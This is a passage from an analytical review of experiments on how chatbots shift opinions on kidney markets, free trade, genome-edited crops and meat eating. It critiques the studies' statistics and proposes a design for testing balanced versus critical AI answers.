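This case resembles meat eating with the sides reversed. Supporters of a kidney market think the ban is gravely wrong because patients die waiting for a transplant. Opponents think a market would be wrong because poor people would feel pressure to sell. The chatbot was either correcting people's views or normalising something bad, depending on who is right. Sheen considered it ethically preferable to shift attitudes towards an expert consensus, but economists have no special authority on whether selling organs is wrong.

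In the first study, 632 people rated the idea from 1 (completely against) to 9 (completely for). Most of them then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued for a market in one of four styles:

- utilitarian, about the lives a market would save
- deontological, about people's right to decide what happens to their own bodies
- emotional, about the suffering of patients and their families
- narrative, through a story such as one about Leila, a village woman who needs a transplant

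The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view, which took about as long as the chat. Their average rating hardly changed (d = 0.04), so a few minutes' thought about kidney sales without a chatbot made little difference. This control is better than a conversation about pets or travel, which would not have tested the effect of thinking about the issue.

All four styles raised support immediately. The utilitarian and deontological arguments together raised it by 0.55 points and the emotional and narrative ones by 0.58, so appeals to reason and to feeling worked about equally well. The styles overlapped. In the sample conversations, for example, the deontological chatbot talked about saving lives as well as personal liberty.

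Sheen asked for the rating again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. The table compares the change among everyone who talked to the chatbot with the change in the control group.

| Time after the chat | People | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 632 | 0.42 | below 0.001 |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 | 0.014 |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

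The thesis gives the last effect as 0.13, but its test statistic and group sizes imply about 0.18.

According to the abstract, the overall change persisted at eighteen weeks. That claim is based on comparing the chatbot group's ratings with its own earlier ones. They rose from 3.95 to 4.27, a statistically significant change, while the control group's went from 3.61 to 3.57, which was not significant. But a significant change in only one group doesn't establish a significant difference between the groups. The two groups' changes differed by 0.36 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.85, so the difference was not significant. The effect might have vanished by then or not faded at all.

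According to the abstract, it was also the case that only narrative arguments still worked at seven weeks. Narrative arguments were the only style with a significant change from the starting rating, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the four styles had similar effects, from 0.14 to 0.22. At eighteen weeks, none of the four effects was significant on its own, and the utilitarian effect (0.25) was about the same as the narrative one (0.24). So the study gives little reason to think that the effects of stories last longer than those of other arguments.

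Only about 61% of the control group and 54% of those who had talked to the chatbot returned for the last survey. If the people who left had reacted differently from those who stayed, the late results could overstate or understate the effect. Still, the effect at one week is good evidence that a four-minute chat can shift opinion on a moral question for several days. It adds to the evidence from the dilemmas study, where differences between the effects of two chatbots lasted two weeks.

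### Free trade and party loyalty

Sheen's second study used GPT-4o and had 867 participants. It covered free trade as well as kidney markets and followed people for only one week. The chatbot argued for the proposal either by explaining why the participant's own party would favour it or by criticising the other party for opposing it. Neither approach worked detectably better than the other.

Sheen expected views on free trade to be harder to shift because people would have thought about it more, but the before-and-after change was the same for both topics (d = 0.27). This is weak evidence against the idea that familiar issues are always harder to shift, although free trade was far more popular from the start and most people aren't morally troubled by it.

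The effect relative to the control group was again clear immediately after the chat (d = 0.36), but a week later it had shrunk to 0.13 and was no longer significant (p = 0.10). The thesis still calls the arguments persuasive "in the long term" because ratings in the chatbot groups remained higher than at the start. The control group's ratings had also risen, so some of the remaining increase was probably not due to the chatbot.

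### An AI that opposes everyone

An AI can push opinion in one direction even when it treats both sides alike, as a study of attitudes to genome-edited crops shows. In *An Experimental Study on Consensus Building With an AI Chatbot*, Ito and Ujiie (2026) recruited 100 people in Japan, 50 who supported introducing such crops (for example, selling them in shops) and 50 who opposed it. Each person spent about ten minutes trying to reach a shared conclusion with GPT-4o, which said it held the opposite opinion to theirs and argued from facts and reasoning.

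Another 100 people had a similar conversation about whether to have lunch at Mos Burger, a hamburger chain, or Hama Sushi.

| Opinion before the chat | People | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| Supported genome-edited crops | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Opposed genome-edited crops | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| Preferred Mos Burger | 50 | 13 (26%) |
| Preferred Hama Sushi | 50 | 16 (32%) |

About the same number of people changed their minds on each subject, 27 on crops and 29 on lunch. The switches on lunch nearly cancelled out, but on crops 23 people switched to support and 4 switched away from it, raising support from 50 people to 69. If switches were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would happen only about three times in 10,000.

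There was no control group, so some people might have switched without the chatbot. The opponents may also have held their view less firmly than the supporters. Another possibility is that GPT-4o's arguments for the crops were better than its arguments against them, because it had more material or because instructions to stick to facts suited that side. In the feminism study, the same model also made a fuller case for one side than for the other. If uneven arguments explain the result, a developer can't ensure a neutral effect just by giving the model symmetrical instructions.

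The paper also reports that people in their fifties and sixties changed their minds less often on both subjects. The finding for the crops looks like a mistake, because the age figures are identical to those for lunch and add up to 29 people, but only 27 changed their minds about the crops.

### Other chatbots about meat and animals

An experiment on cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, comes closer to comparing balanced and one-sided answers. Ou, Ho and Wijaya (2025), in *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*, varied whether a chatbot's correction of misinformation was one-sided or two-sided, and whether the chatbot seemed to have high or low expertise. People found two-sided corrections more credible when they came from the chatbot that seemed more expert. Credibility was linked to people's attitudes towards cultivated meat and their intentions to eat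 it.

That link comes from a mediation analysis like the one in the dilemmas study, so it doesn't show that people who read two-sided corrections ended up with different attitudes overall. A two-sided correction also concedes something to the other side but still concludes that a claim is false, whereas a balanced answer about eating meat reaches no conclusion. The experiment is more useful as a hint that an AI could object to a practice and acknowledge the other side without losing credibility, as long as users think it knows the subject.

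Several other projects have used chatbots to change how people see animals, but they compare different ways of advocating:

- *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019) describes a pair of chatbots on Facebook Messenger, built before large language models were common, that argued against eating meat. One chose its arguments according to whether the user cared more about health or about the environment and animals, and the other ignored this. Each had 50 participants.
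- *Wild Narratives* (2024) randomly assigned 240 people to eight versions of a chatbot that spoke as an animal, to see how its design affected empathy and attitudes towards animals.
- *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) had language models play both the persuader and the meat eater. The paper itself notes research showing that models don't always mimic human participants accurately, so its results can't stand in for an experiment on people.

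An objection can also have opposite effects on different people. *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026) found that an animal-welfare message made people more willing to buy plant-based meat only if they were less attached to meat, and that it could put others off. The study concerned public campaigns, not AI, and measured shopping intentions. But if chatbots' objections work the same way, they may be least likely to persuade the people who critics think most need correcting.

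### The missing comparison

To measure the lost correction on meat, researchers would randomly assign people to a balanced answer, a critical answer or no AI conversation, then ask everyone how wrong eating meat is. The closest existing experiments each fall short of this design. The American policy experiment had all three kinds of group but covered guns and taxes. The study of economic growth and the environment compared a balanced chatbot with an opposing one, but the opposing one contradicted whatever each person thought. The three-week study of sycophancy compared neutral and challenging AIs, but on users' personal decisions and conflicts.

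Models have differed in how they discuss farmed animals. When Jotautaitė and colleagues gave four models statements about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71% of them, while the other three mostly accepted them. The models also used euphemisms in 54% of their replies about farmed animals, compared with 22% for animals such as cats and dogs. An experimenter could show people real model answers of each kind and test which ones change their views.

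It is hard to predict whether a balanced answer about meat would make users more or less accepting of eating it than no conversation would. Hearing the case against might make them less accepting, but they would also hear the case in favour. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* explains that people who feel uneasy about eating animals can relieve the unease by rationalising the practice. A balanced answer might give them reasons to do so, and could therefore normalise meat eating even if nobody took it as an endorsement.

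An experiment large enough to detect a lost correction could still be much too small to rule out normalisation. If the critical answer moved people as far as Sheen's chatbot did (d = 0.42) and the balanced answer moved nobody, about 90 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group to have the same chance of showing that the balanced answer's own effect was smaller than d = 0.1.

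The result would also apply only to answers that include the objection. To test the effect of leaving it out, researchers would need another group whose chatbot gives a pork recipe without comment, and perhaps one whose chatbot adds a sentence about how the pig lived.
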